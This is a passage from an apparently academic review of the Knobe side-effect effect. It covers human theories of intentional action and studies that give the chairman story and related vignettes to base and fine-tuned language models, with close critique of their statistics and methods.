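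Knobe proposes that evaluation is part of the concept of intentional action. In his early account, the concept exists to help us assign praise and blame. People deserve blame for a bad outcome if they foresaw it, but they deserve praise for a good one only if they tried to bring it about, so "intentionally" follows the same rule. The mixed judge described above always applies this rule, but people don't. In one story, a woman fills in an empty pond to prevent a plague of mosquitoes, knowing that this will sadden the children who play beside it, and deeply regrets making them sad. Most people say that she didn't sadden them intentionally, even though she foresaw this bad effect.

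In Knobe's revised account, which he developed with Dean Pettit, people compare the agent's attitude with the attitude they think he ought to have, much as coffee at 20°C counts as cold while beer at the same temperature doesn't. We expect people to be reluctant to harm the environment, so an indifferent agent is already more willing than he should be, and we call the harm intentional. We expect people to be keen to help it, so an equally indifferent agent is less willing than he should be, and we don't call the help intentional. The account also fits the pond case, because the woman is as reluctant as we would want her to be, so we don't call the harm intentional.

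Richard Holton proposed a related explanation, that people violate a norm intentionally if they do so knowingly, but conform to one intentionally only if they are guided by it. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) point out that this covers every norm about what people ought to do, including norms that aren't moral, which would help explain the case of the sales in New Jersey.

Many philosophers dislike these accounts because they make a question about the agent's mind depend on the values of whoever is answering it. Frank Hindriks and others have tried to use the *agent's* values instead. The chairman presumably knows that harming the environment counts against the program, and he ignores it. A story about a terrorist tests this idea. He discovers a bomb in a nightclub full of Americans, whom he would like to see dead, and defuses it only because his son is inside. He regards saving the Americans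 as a bad side effect, yet only 23% of people in one study said that he saved them intentionally. Hindriks can explain this by requiring that the agent also be indifferent to the effect, which the terrorist isn't. Cova tested that version in two further studies and concluded that it fails too. Knobe's revised account can explain the terrorist result, since we expect people to want to save lives and he doesn't want to. That account seems the best supported so far, with perceived desire also explaining part of people's judgments.

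How bad the side effect is and what the agent stands to gain play little part in any of these explanations. Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues, in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, discuss earlier evidence that even legal experts rate a very bad side effect as more intentional than a somewhat bad one, and suggest that this may be another form of the side-effect effect. Waldmann and Wiegmann, in *The role of the primary effect in the assessment of intentionality*, report experiments in which judgments also depended on the good effect the agent was pursuing, which they explain by the strength of the agent's reasons. Someone who pollutes a river to save a city has a far stronger reason than someone who does it for profit, even if both foresee that the pollution will kill the fish. The two chairman stories can't test this explanation, because the chairman acts for the same profit in both.

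## The chairman story given to chat models

In early 2023, Park and colleagues gave the chairman story to text-davinci-003, a fine-tuned OpenAI model from late 2022 that people often call GPT-3.5. The story was one of 14 studies they took from Many Labs 2. They left out the project's other 14, some because they relied on pictures or compared countries. Each prompt gave instructions on the answer format, then the survey, then a checklist that repeated the instructions. They collected 520 runs each of the harm and help versions.

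The researchers had registered their analysis in advance but couldn't carry it out. In the chairman study and five others, the model gave the same answer to one of the main questions in at least 99% of runs, which left almost no variation to analyse. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answers questions of opinion about as uniformly as people answer 2 + 2.

The uniform answers were ratings of blame and praise, not answers about whether the chairman acted intentionally. In each run, the model answered Knobe's yes-or-no question about intention and rated, from 1 to 7, how much blame or praise the chairman deserved. It gave the maximum blame in all 520 runs of the harm version. In the help version, it gave the maximum praise in 516 runs, the second-highest rating in one and no praise in three. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports the answers to the yes-or-no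 question, so the study doesn't establish whether text-davinci-003 shows the side-effect effect.

Even the ratings are hard to interpret. People in Many Labs 2 gave far more blame than praise, while the model gave nearly the maximum of both. Park and colleagues then reversed the answer options, so that the praise scale started with "a lot" and ended with none. With the order reversed, 501 of 520 runs of the help version gave no praise, while 487 of 520 runs of the harm version still gave the maximum blame. The table shows the resulting averages.

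| Who answered | Blame for the harm | Praise for the help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Many Labs 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| text-davinci-003, "a lot" listed last | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| text-davinci-003, "a lot" listed first | 6.6 | 1.2 | 5.4 |

Depending on the order, a researcher who used only one would have concluded that the model either lacks the human asymmetry between blame and praise or exaggerates it. Park and colleagues suspect that the model favours the last option in a long list. Its answers about politics fit this explanation. It selected "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of runs when that option came last, and "strongly liberal" in 99.3% when the order was reversed. Position cannot fully explain the blame rating, however, because it stayed the same when the order was reversed, as did five of the other eight uniform answers in the paper.

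### The same model on trolleys and kissing

The trolley answers were closer to people's, at least in that the model, like people, accepted diverting the trolley more often than pushing the man. Of 1,030 runs, 36% judged the diversion permissible and none judged the push permissible. Most people, however, allow the diversion.

Its answer about the push was very stable. With the answer options reversed, it allowed the push in only 7 of 1,030 runs. To test whether the answers were uniform because the prompt didn't describe anyone in particular, the researchers told the model to respond as a person with a random age, gender, religion, ethnicity and level of education. It rejected the push in all 982 of these runs, which covered 384 different combinations of traits.

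These results don't show whether the model distinguishes harm as a means from harm as a side effect. As in the human studies, the push is also a physical assault, and the question was about permissibility. A model that always objects to pushing people off bridges would have answered the same way.

One study in the set did produce usable ratings of intention. Yoel Inbar and colleagues had used the side-effect effect as an indirect measure of disapproval. If people are more willing to call an effect intentional when they think it is bad, someone who disapproves of gay couples should be more willing to say that a film-maker intentionally encouraged gay couples to kiss than straight couples. In the original study, 44 participants rated the encouragement as more intentional for gay couples than for straight couples (4.36 compared with 2.91), and in the gay-couples condition the ratings rose with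 a person's sensitivity to disgust. Many Labs 2 found practically no difference among 7,117 people, with averages of 3.48 and 3.51.

The model matched neither result. Park and colleagues found that it rated the encouragement as *less* intentional for gay couples (4.45) than for straight couples (5.59), with d = −0.58 (95% confidence interval −0.71 to −0.45). By Inbar's reasoning, this would mean the model disapproves of straight couples kissing, which is hard to believe. Perhaps OpenAI's fine-tuning made the model less likely to say anything that could sound like an accusation against gay people, but Park and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't reverse the answer options here, and the chairman ratings show that option order can affect one condition much more than the other.

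The model's answers in this study varied about as much as people's did, with standard deviations of 2.14 and 1.79, compared with 1.87 and 1.84 in Many Labs 2. So the model could give varied answers about intention, and its uniformity elsewhere depended on the question.

### Four models from 2023

Almost a year later, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues did report answers to the intention question in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023). They repeated eight experiments on four models released that year: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b. For the chairman story, they generated 100 responses with each model and compared them with human responses from a replication led by Florian Cova.

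The researchers told the models to reply with a number and not explain their reasoning. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro nearly always complied. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 often wrote much more, so the researchers used text-processing rules to extract the answers. They dropped 12 of Claude 2.1's responses to the harm version and one of Llama 2's because these contained no valid rating.

GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro called the harm intentional every time and never called the help intentional. Almeida and colleagues measure the difference between the versions with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the answers are unrelated to the version of the story and 1 if the version completely determines them. Cramér's V was 1.00 for these three models and 0.39 for Llama 2, which is still a significant difference. For Knobe's 78 park visitors, it is about 0.59.

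The three models therefore answered exactly as the valence judge and the mixed judge described earlier would. Llama 2 tended to give the same answers, but much less consistently. None of the four answered like a pure aim judge or a pure foresight judge.

"Every time" seems to cover only about 40 to 50 answers per model in the analysis of intention, instead of the 100 the design suggests. When answers split perfectly, the χ² statistic is about equal to the number of answers, and the paper reports values between 38 and 50 for these three models. If 25 of the answers came from the harm version, a model that answers "not intentional" on one run in ten would still have about a 7% chance of never giving that answer. All three models split completely, so it is very unlikely that any of them was answering at random, but the exact percentages are less certain than a standard deviation of zero suggests.

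### Whether blame explains the intention answers

The four models also rated blame and praise, and all of them rated the two versions differently. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 tended to give more blame for the harm and more praise for the help than people did. Claude 2.1's ratings differed much less between the versions, yet its answers about intention differed as completely as GPT-4's. It rated the praise at 3 on every run, which Almeida and colleagues take to mean that the chairman doesn't deserve much.

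This doesn't fit well with a simple theory in which a model's blame determines its judgment of intention. Under that theory, we would expect the model with the smallest difference in blame and praise to show a smaller difference in intention too. Llama 2 fits poorly in the opposite way, because it gave a lot of both blame and praise but its intention answers differed less than those of Knobe's park visitors. Across these models, the size of one difference poorly predicts the size of the other.

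But the results don't rule out a role for blame, because yes-or-no answers don't show degrees. If a model says "intentionally" whenever its rating is above 4, it will call the harm intentional and the help not intentional, whether it rates them 5 and 3 or 6 and 0. Claude 2.1's ratings for harm and help still differed significantly, so a threshold between them would produce the pattern that Almeida and colleagues found.

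Another complication is that the models, like the human participants, rated blame or praise before judging intention. A language model bases each answer on all the preceding text, including its own earlier answers, so the blame rating was part of the input for the intention judgment. Park and colleagues saw an earlier answer affect later ones in text-davinci-003. Runs in which the model had called itself liberal went on to give slightly more liberal answers about morality than runs in which it had called itself conservative, even though the label depended only on the order of the options. A high blame rating could similarly make a model more likely to answer "intentionally", and it might have answered differently if asked only about intention.

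Almeida and colleagues report that the ratings predicted the intention answers when they analysed people and models together (χ² = 6.69), but this is weak evidence. They used logistic regression, which has no finite best fit when one factor predicts the answers perfectly, as the version of the story does for three of the models. Some of the χ² values they report for interactions are negative, as low as about −3,368. A chi-squared statistic can't be negative, so the calculation probably failed.

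A model allows a more direct experiment. A researcher can write the first answer herself, giving the chairman a blame rating of 0 in half of the runs and 6 in the other half, and then let the model answer the question about intention. If the intention answer follows the inserted rating, blame can influence it. If the intention answer is the same with either rating, and also when the question about blame is left out, the blame rating doesn't produce it. Researchers can't do this with people, who would notice that the first answer wasn't theirs.

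### Why a thousand runs aren't a thousand participants

Both papers apply statistical tests designed for human samples to repeated runs of a model. In the survey by Schmidt-Petri and colleagues, the 9.5% of Germans who didn't call the harm intentional are people who disagree with the rest. If a model gives that answer on 9.5% of its runs, the figure is only the probability that the model gives that answer to that prompt.

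Researchers can also change this probability without changing the model, by adjusting its temperature. Almeida and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature to 1.2 instead of the default 1 because preliminary tests had shown very little variation at the default. With two possible answers, that change lowers a 95% share to about 92%. Human populations have no comparable setting, so it isn't clear which temperature to use when comparing the model's percentage with the human figure.

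Low variation also inflates effect sizes. In another of the studies that Park and colleagues repeated, people judge an expensive scarf to be a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even though the coat costs more. Many Labs 2 participants rated the scarf at 5.50 and the coat at 4.61, which gives d = 0.78. The model rated them at 5.97 and 3.99, which gives d = 9.25. The model's difference was a little over twice the human one, but its d was almost twelve times as large, because d divides the difference by the standard deviation and the model's answers hardly varied.

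The more serious problem is that extra runs reduce only one source of error. Suppose that a researcher wants to know a model's average rating for stories of a certain kind. She writes *k* stories and runs each one *n* times. If τ is the standard deviation of the true averages from story to story, and σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same story, then the standard error of her estimate is

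SE = √(τ²/*k* + σ²/(*kn*))

With hypothetical values of τ = 0.5 and σ = 1, running one story 1,000 times gives a standard error of 0.50, and a million runs would barely lower it. Running 50 stories 20 times each takes the same number of calls to the model and gives a standard error of 0.08. The confidence intervals in a single-story study leave out τ, so they are much too narrow for claims about other stories.

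### Recall or judgment

Both papers used the standard chairman story, so GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro may have given their uniform answers by repeating the published result, without taking into account what the chairman wanted or foresaw.

Models can give uniform answers even when recall is an unlikely explanation. Park and colleagues repeated a famous experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people are more willing to travel to another shop to save a few dollars on a cheap item than to save the same amount on an expensive one. In all 1,040 runs, text-davinci-003 chose to travel, whichever item was discounted. If it had been repeating the published finding, its answers would have differed between the two items. Almeida and colleagues also gave GPT-4 nine short cases about deception from a study that hadn't yet appeared in print. It gave the same answer on every run in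 six of them, while 10% to 40% of people departed from the expected answer in each case.

The praise ratings from text-davinci-003 are another reason for doubt. In Knobe's article, people gave little praise for the help. If the model had been recalling this, it should have given little praise in either order of the options, but it gave the maximum when that option was listed last. So models can give uniform answers without recalling a result, and they can fail to reproduce a famous one. GPT-4's answers to the chairman story may still have been recalled.

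To find out, researchers need to change the story. The best demonstration comes from a study of moral ratings. Danica Dillion and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios from published experiments correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words in each to change its meaning greatly. The researchers had 374 people rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and ran each query ten times on four models. One of these was CENTAUR, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

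| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 2.20 |

In one scenario, a person cuts off a village elder's beard to shame him. Schröder and colleagues changed one letter, turning "shame" into "shave", so that the act was no longer an assault. People's average rating rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.9 to −3.8. In another scenario, a runner takes a shortcut during a marathon to win, and in the new version the runner follows the course to win. People's rating rose from −2.5 to 1.2, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at about −3.9. Some changes did affect GPT-4o-mini's ratings. When traps for stray cats became traps for rats, its rating rose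 from −4.0 to −1.6, though people's rose further, from −2.8 to 1.2.

In the beard scenario, the act stays the same and only the person's aim changes, so a model that tracked aims would have judged the two versions differently. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning, as one would expect if the originals, or sentences much like them, had appeared in the training data.

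The study has some limitations. The ratings were about ethics, not intention. Some of the new sentences are bizarre, such as one about a man who blocks his wife from leaving earth. A model might treat "shave" as a misprint for "shame", although the instructions said that strange wording wasn't an error. People also disagreed more about many of the new versions, and their average ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, which tends to lower correlations. The evidence is stronger for the two OpenAI models than for the other two. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original and reworded scenarios correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people. The correlations for Llama 3.1 and CENTAUR were 0.80 and 0.83, which didn't differ significantly from people's after correction for multiple tests. However, a second analysis found that these two models responded to the rewording differently from people.

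The same method would work well on the chairman story. In the help version, the chairman could say that he doesn't care at all about profit and just wants to help the environment. This would change few of the words but make the help his aim, so a model that bases its answer on his aim should switch from "not intentional" to "intentional", while a model that had only memorised the usual answer would keep answering "not intentional". Neither Park and colleagues nor Almeida and colleagues tried a change like this.

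Results on unfamiliar stories suggest that recall isn't the whole explanation, at least for two of the models. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 gave higher ratings of intention in newly generated stories when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable. A model can't produce that pattern by remembering what people say about the chairman. But these stories vary the role of the harm and don't compare harm with help, so they don't explain why the same two models' answers about the chairman's harm and help differ so completely.

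These models are all old now, and a brief search in October 2026 found no replication of the chairman story on a model released in 2025 or 2026, though one may well exist. The nearest later test of the side-effect effect, *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), used Llama, Mistral and Gemma, citing model descriptions from 2023 and 2024. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* includes GPT-5, but its stories are about harmless acts that break a taboo. The gap matters because Almeida and colleagues told their models not to explain themselves, while many newer models reason at length before they answer. Reasoning might lead a model to give the same answer to both versions of the story, because the chairman's attitude is the same in each. It might instead lead the model to identify the experiment, explain Knobe's result and still give the answers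 Knobe found.

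## Eighty side-effect stories given to base and fine-tuned models

A model could answer the chairman story by repeating Knobe's published result, but this is harder with dozens of less famous stories about gadgets, weed killer and nursing homes. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli gave 80 such stories to language models in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They tested six base models and the fine-tuned version of each, so their results are also evidence on whether the side-effect effect comes from fine-tuning. All six are fairly small models from 2023 and 2024 that anyone can download: two Llama models from Meta, one model from Mistral, and three Gemma 2 models from Google.

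The 80 stories come from *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* (Ngo, Kelly and colleagues, 2015). Forty have a harmful side effect and 40 have a beneficial one. They all follow Knobe's pattern, in which someone pursues a goal knowing that it will have a side effect they don't care about. In one, Bill releases a gadget in time for a deadline, indifferent to its effect on babies. The story ends "Bill knew his gadget would kill babies", and the question is "Did Bill intentionally cause the death of babies?" The models had to answer with a number from 0 to 10, which the researchers interpreted as a scale from not intentional to fully intentional.

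Each model answered each story 283 times, at temperatures drawn at random between 0.85 and 1.15. For each run, the researchers averaged the model's ratings separately for the 40 harmful stories and the 40 beneficial ones, then averaged these results across runs. The asymmetry gap is the mean rating for the harmful stories minus the mean rating for the beneficial ones. In the table, the last number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts.

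| Model | Base, harm | Base, help | Base, gap | Fine-tuned, harm | Fine-tuned, help | Fine-tuned, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
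| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

Raimondi and colleagues compare the models with human ratings from *Intentionality attribution and emotion* (Zucchelli, Starita and colleagues, 2019), in which 22 people rated 20 of the stories. The average ratings were 7.62 for harm and 4.47 for help, a gap of 3.15.

All six fine-tuned models rate harm as more intentional than help, as people do, and the gap is much larger than in their base versions. Fine-tuning raised the harm ratings by 2.6 to 5.2 points. It also raised the help ratings in five of the models, by 1.0 to 2.8 points, so the gap in those models grew only because the harm ratings rose more. In the sixth, Gemma-2-27B, the help rating fell by 0.7 points.

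Raimondi and colleagues also conclude that the gap grows with model size. This holds for the three Gemma models but not for the two Llama models, where the 1B model has a slightly larger gap than the 8B one (though they come from different releases). Between Gemma 2B and 9B, both ratings rise, but the harm rating rises more. Between 9B and 27B, the harm rating is already near the top of the scale, and the whole increase comes from the help rating dropping from 6.09 to 3.76. Three models from one family are too few to establish a rule about size, especially when the gap grows for a different reason at each step.

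### Level and gap

We also need the level, which is the midpoint of the two ratings, because the gap doesn't show how readily a judge calls side effects intentional in general.

Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B rates harm at 8.15 and help at 6.55, so its level is 7.35 and its gap is 1.60. People rate them at 7.62 and 4.47, for a level of 6.05 and a gap of 3.15. The model rates harm 0.53 points higher than people do and help 2.08 points higher. The larger difference for help shrinks its gap, so by the gap alone the model looks about half as biased as people, even though it is no more careful about calling bad side effects intentional. Nobody in these stories is trying to bring about the side effect, so a judge who went by the characters' aims would rate both near 0. By that standard, the model does worse than people.

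If we count every average above 5 as "intentional", people judge the harm intentional and the help unintentional. Both effects count as intentional for fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and, just barely, Llama-3.2-1B, as they do for the foresight judge described earlier. This conversion is rough, because an average of 6.55 could come from many 10s mixed with some 0s.

The level of the ratings and the gap between harm and help can vary separately in people too. In one experiment in Zucchelli's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Does intentionality decision-making depend on who you are?*, participants with strong autistic traits rated both harmful and helpful side effects as more intentional than a control group did. On a longer scale than the one above, they averaged 73.4 for harm and 45.1 for help, while the controls averaged 63.7 and 36.4. Their ratings were about 9 points higher, but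 the gap was almost the same in both groups, at about 28 points for them and 27 for the controls.

Among the fine-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B, one of the two smallest in the study, comes closest to people's ratings, with 7.76 for harm and 4.68 for help. The gap between harm and help ratings for the 27B model from the same family is nearly twice the human gap, so the 2B model's close match is probably a coincidence.

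Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B might rate good side effects at 6.55 because the people in the stories know what will happen, or because fine-tuning made it more likely to give high numbers. We can't tell which from the 80 stories, because they all state that the person knew about the side effect and didn't care. One test would be to change the last sentence so that the person has no idea what will happen. If the rating for good side effects then fell to 2, foresight would explain most of the original 6.55. If it stayed near 6.55, the model would be giving high numbers whatever the person knew. Fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B can't be giving high numbers across the board, because it rates good side effects at 3.76.

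The human research gives another reason to look at the two ratings separately. Ngo and colleagues argue that the asymmetry comes from two processes. They found that a stronger negative emotional reaction to a harmful story predicted a higher intention rating, but emotion made no difference for helpful stories. For those, the rarer people thought the behaviour was, the less intentional they rated the help. The researchers also gave 386 people online a neutral version of the chairman story, in which the plan turns the product yellow. People rated the change of colour as less intentional than the harm and more intentional than the help. So people seem to raise their ratings for bad side effects and lower them for good ones.

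Gemma-2-27B is the only model in which fine-tuning moved the ratings for good and bad side effects in opposite directions. In the other five, fine-tuning did not lower the ratings for good side effects. Testing those five on a story with a neutral side effect, such as a yellow product, would show whether they rate good side effects lower than neutral ones.

### The human comparison

The human gap of 3.15 is less solid than it looks, because it comes from 22 people who used the 0 to 10 scale but saw a quarter of the stories, in Italian translation. Raimondi and colleagues chose 283 runs to match the 283 participants in the first experiment by Ngo and colleagues, but those participants rated only 30 of the stories, in longer versions and on a scale from 1 to 8. Only 20 people rated all 80 stories, also from 1 to 8, while in a brain scanner, and the analysis covers 16 of them.

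These 22 weren't typical participants either. Zucchelli and colleagues were studying alexithymia, a personality trait that makes it hard to recognise and describe one's own feelings. According to Zucchelli's thesis, the experiment had 44 students selected from 200, 22 who scored very high on the trait and 22 who scored very low. For the less dramatic harms, the low-alexithymia group's ratings averaged 7.88 and the high-alexithymia group's averaged 6.19. Raimondi and colleagues don't say which group their 22 people belong to, and the human gap depends on which group it was.

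Brain damage may reduce the gap even further. Starita, Degni and colleagues (2025), in *Lesion to the vmPFC abolishes intentionality (mis)attribution in the Knobe effect*, found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion, rated good and bad side effects as about equally intentional. This contradicts the earlier finding that such patients do show the effect. The disagreement matters for theories based on emotion and is another reason not to treat any single number as the definitive human gap.

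Ngo and colleagues found that as people worked through a long series of stories, their ratings for harm drifted down and their ratings for help drifted up. A language model given one story per prompt has no earlier stories to influence its answer, so the gap between its harm and help ratings is better compared with the gap in people's answers to the first few stories than with their average gap over the whole set.

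The harmful and beneficial stories aren't closely matched, which affects both people and models. Bill's counterpart is Robyn, whose invention will help toddlers, but the good of helping toddlers is much smaller than the harm of killing babies. In another pair, one pilot's bombs will kill innocent civilians and another's will liberate the townsfolk. Ngo and colleagues varied the details deliberately so that people in the scanner couldn't guess the outcome before reading it. As a result, the stories differ in severity as well as moral valence. Zucchelli found that people rated side effects involving life and health as more intentional than milder ones, whether good or bad. Some of the gap between the harmful and beneficial stories may therefore come from how much is at stake.

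One of the questions also differs. In the list in Zucchelli's appendix, the question about a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug asks whether she caused fatal bleeding, and leaves out "intentionally". The correct answer is obviously yes, so unless the omission is a misprint in the thesis, it would slightly raise the average for harm.

Fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B's ratings of the harmful stories seem not to depend on how severe the harm is. The 40 ratings average 9.92, only 3.2 points short of the maximum in total, so almost all of them must be close to 10. Yet the harms range from killing babies to offending a church by protesting outside it.

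### Whether fine-tuning creates the effect

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is the main cause of the side-effect effect in language models. They have good evidence that fine-tuned models show the effect, since it appears in all six models, from three companies, but much weaker evidence that base models lack it.

The base models' averages lie between 3.55 and 5.59. Their small gaps don't show whether they followed the stories. A model that picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would average about 5 for both kinds of story, so its gap would be about zero. A model that followed every story perfectly would also have a gap of zero if it judged harm and help equally intentional.

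The prompt makes it more likely that the base models weren't really using the scale. It asks for a number from 0 to 10 but doesn't say what the ends mean, whereas Zucchelli's participants could see that 0 meant "unintentional" and 10 meant "completely intentional". Fine-tuning trains a model extensively to infer what the person making such a request wants. For a base model, almost any number could plausibly follow "Answer:". *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which compares versions of the OLMo models, leaves out base models for a similar reason: the evaluation is reliable only if a model follows instructions consistently.

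Researchers could check whether the base models can use the rating scale by giving them stories with obvious answers. In one, a man might poison his rival, and in another, a man might trip and knock a stranger into a pond. If a base model rated the first at 9 and the second at 1, it could clearly use the scale, and its lack of a gap on the side-effect stories would be evidence about how it attributes intention. Researchers could also drop the scale and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no".

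Some of the base models also have a small gap already. For base Gemma-2-9B it is 0.51, and repeated sampling alone gives this figure a standard error of only about 0.05. The model therefore does treat these particular harmful and beneficial stories slightly differently. Whether it would do so with other stories is less clear. If the average ratings of individual stories had a standard deviation of 2 points (a made-up but reasonable figure), the gap between two sets of 40 stories would have a standard error of

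√(2²/40 + 2²/40) ≈ 0.45

On this assumption, even the smallest gap among the fine-tuned models, 1.60, is more than three standard errors above zero, while the largest gap among the base models is about one standard error above zero. So we can be fairly confident that the fine-tuned models would show the effect on new stories of this kind, but the base models might show a small effect or none.

The paper's own significance tests treat the 283 runs as if they were 283 participants, with the problems described in the previous section. The reported variation between runs is also surprisingly large. For fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B, the average help rating has a standard deviation of 1.76 across runs. If the 40 ratings in a run were independent, that standard deviation could be at most 5/√40, or about 0.79, because a single rating between 0 and 10 cannot have a standard deviation above 5. Either something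 moved many of the ratings in a run up or down together, or the published figure measures a different kind of variation. The researchers used a fixed random seed and varied the temperature, and either choice might have linked the answers.

All the models also saw the same prompt, and small changes to a prompt can greatly affect a model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers to moral questions changed when "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". Ngo and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in people by switching the ends of the scale from trial to trial. Doing the same with the models would also test for a habit of giving high numbers. If 10 meant "not intentional at all", a model with that habit would seem to judge every action unintentional.

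Even if base models really have no gap, the comparison can't show whether fine-tuning produces one by training the model on people's preferences or by teaching it to follow instructions. People's preferences may teach the model to condemn Bill, or the base model may have already learned the human pattern from its training text and only need to learn how to answer questions before it can show that pattern. To find out, researchers could train a base model to use rating scales for morally neutral subjects, such as the size of animals or the length of rivers, and then give it the 80 stories. A gap at that point couldn't have come from training on moral preferences.

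Indirect evidence suggests that base models already have part of what they would need to show the gap. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. It finds that the base models already distinguish several kinds of moral language internally, and that later training alters these distinctions but doesn't introduce them. If the same is true of the models that Raimondi and colleagues tested, an inability to tell good outcomes from bad ones doesn't explain why the base versions show no gap.

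*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) likewise finds a moral pattern in a base model, this time in its answers. The study compares which option OLMo-3 judges to be right with which it picks when it has to act. In the base model, an incentive widens the difference in probability by 0.017 (interval 0.012 to 0.022). The researchers calculated this from the probabilities of the option letters in eight different orders, so the base model did not have to follow instructions. They present the result only as a description of the base model, because the plain-text format gives misleading results for chat models. Any study that gives both kinds of model the same text may therefore be unfair to one of them.

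*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measures the effects of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, on pairs of moral sentences. Fine-tuning reduced the total effect by 48% in Llama-3.2-1B, one of the models in which Raimondi and colleagues found a much larger gap after fine-tuning. Whatever produces the gap in that model is therefore more specific than a stronger response to moral content in general.

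None of these studies used side-effect stories, and nobody seems to have compared base and fine-tuned versions of newer models on such stories yet. On other moral questions, fine-tuning doesn't always push models the same way. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examines conflicts between what a culture expects and what a person would prefer. Fine-tuning made Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen more likely to side with the person's preference, while it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to side with the culture. By contrast, the gap between harm and help grew with fine-tuning in all six models that Raimondi and colleagues tested, including Llama and Mistral.

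## Experiments that vary whether harm is a means or a side effect

In the chairman story and the 80 stories that follow its pattern, the outcome is always a side effect, good in some versions and bad in others. A better test of whether a judge follows aims keeps the outcome bad and varies whether the person needs it to achieve their goal. If a model rates harm as more intended when it is a means than when it is a side effect, its answers depend on more than whether the outcome is good or bad, because the harm is bad either way.

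*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) presents OffTheRails, a set of 400 short dilemmas that vary whether harm is a means or a side effect. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 gave higher intention ratings when the harm was a means. This is the most direct evidence so far that models' answers depend on what the person in the story is trying to achieve, though its strength depends on how the stories work and what the ratings looked like.

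### How OffTheRails builds a story

Psychologists usually write vignettes by hand, a few at a time. Fränken and colleagues start instead from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and have GPT-4 fill in the details. When the harm is a means, the arrows form a chain:

action → harm → good outcome

When the harm is a side effect, the action is a common cause of both outcomes:

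harm ← action → good outcome

Blocking the harm removes the good outcome in the chain but not in the common-cause graph.

The researchers vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect, along with two other factors. The first, evitability, is whether the harm would have been avoided if the agent had acted otherwise. In the inevitable versions, an outside cause would produce the same harm anyway. The second is whether the agent acts or fails to stop someone else from acting. Each of the three factors has two options, so each scenario has eight versions, and the 50 scenarios make 400 stories.

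One scenario is about Noor, an architect who can renovate a city park. In the version where the harm is a means and is avoidable, she wants to improve some of the park's facilities, and "as a means to" this, the renovation requires taking a much-loved space away from the community for a while. Residents will be inconvenienced and disappointed. She renovates the park, though none of this would happen if she left it alone. In the inevitable version, the city has ordered construction that would close the space and upset the residents even if Noor did nothing. In the omission version, the renovation is her colleague's project, and Noor could prevent it but doesn't.

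Before asking about intention, the researchers had 80 people rate the harms and benefits in ten scenarios from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). The researchers had asked GPT-4 for mild and severe versions, and people rated the severe harms 1.42 points lower than the mild ones. People rated the harms about equally bad in the means stories and the side-effect stories. The main experiment used only the mild harms and benefits.

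An earlier set of stories had shown the need to compare the severity of the harms. For *Off The Rails* (2023), Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues had five members of their lab rate the harms from 1 to 5. The average was 4.10 in the means stories and 2.80 in the side-effect stories. In one means story, a military strategist orders the killing of a child; in one side-effect story, a longer school day makes kindergarten children tired. Anyone who found the strategist's story more sinister might have been responding to the child's death rather than to whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

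### What people answered

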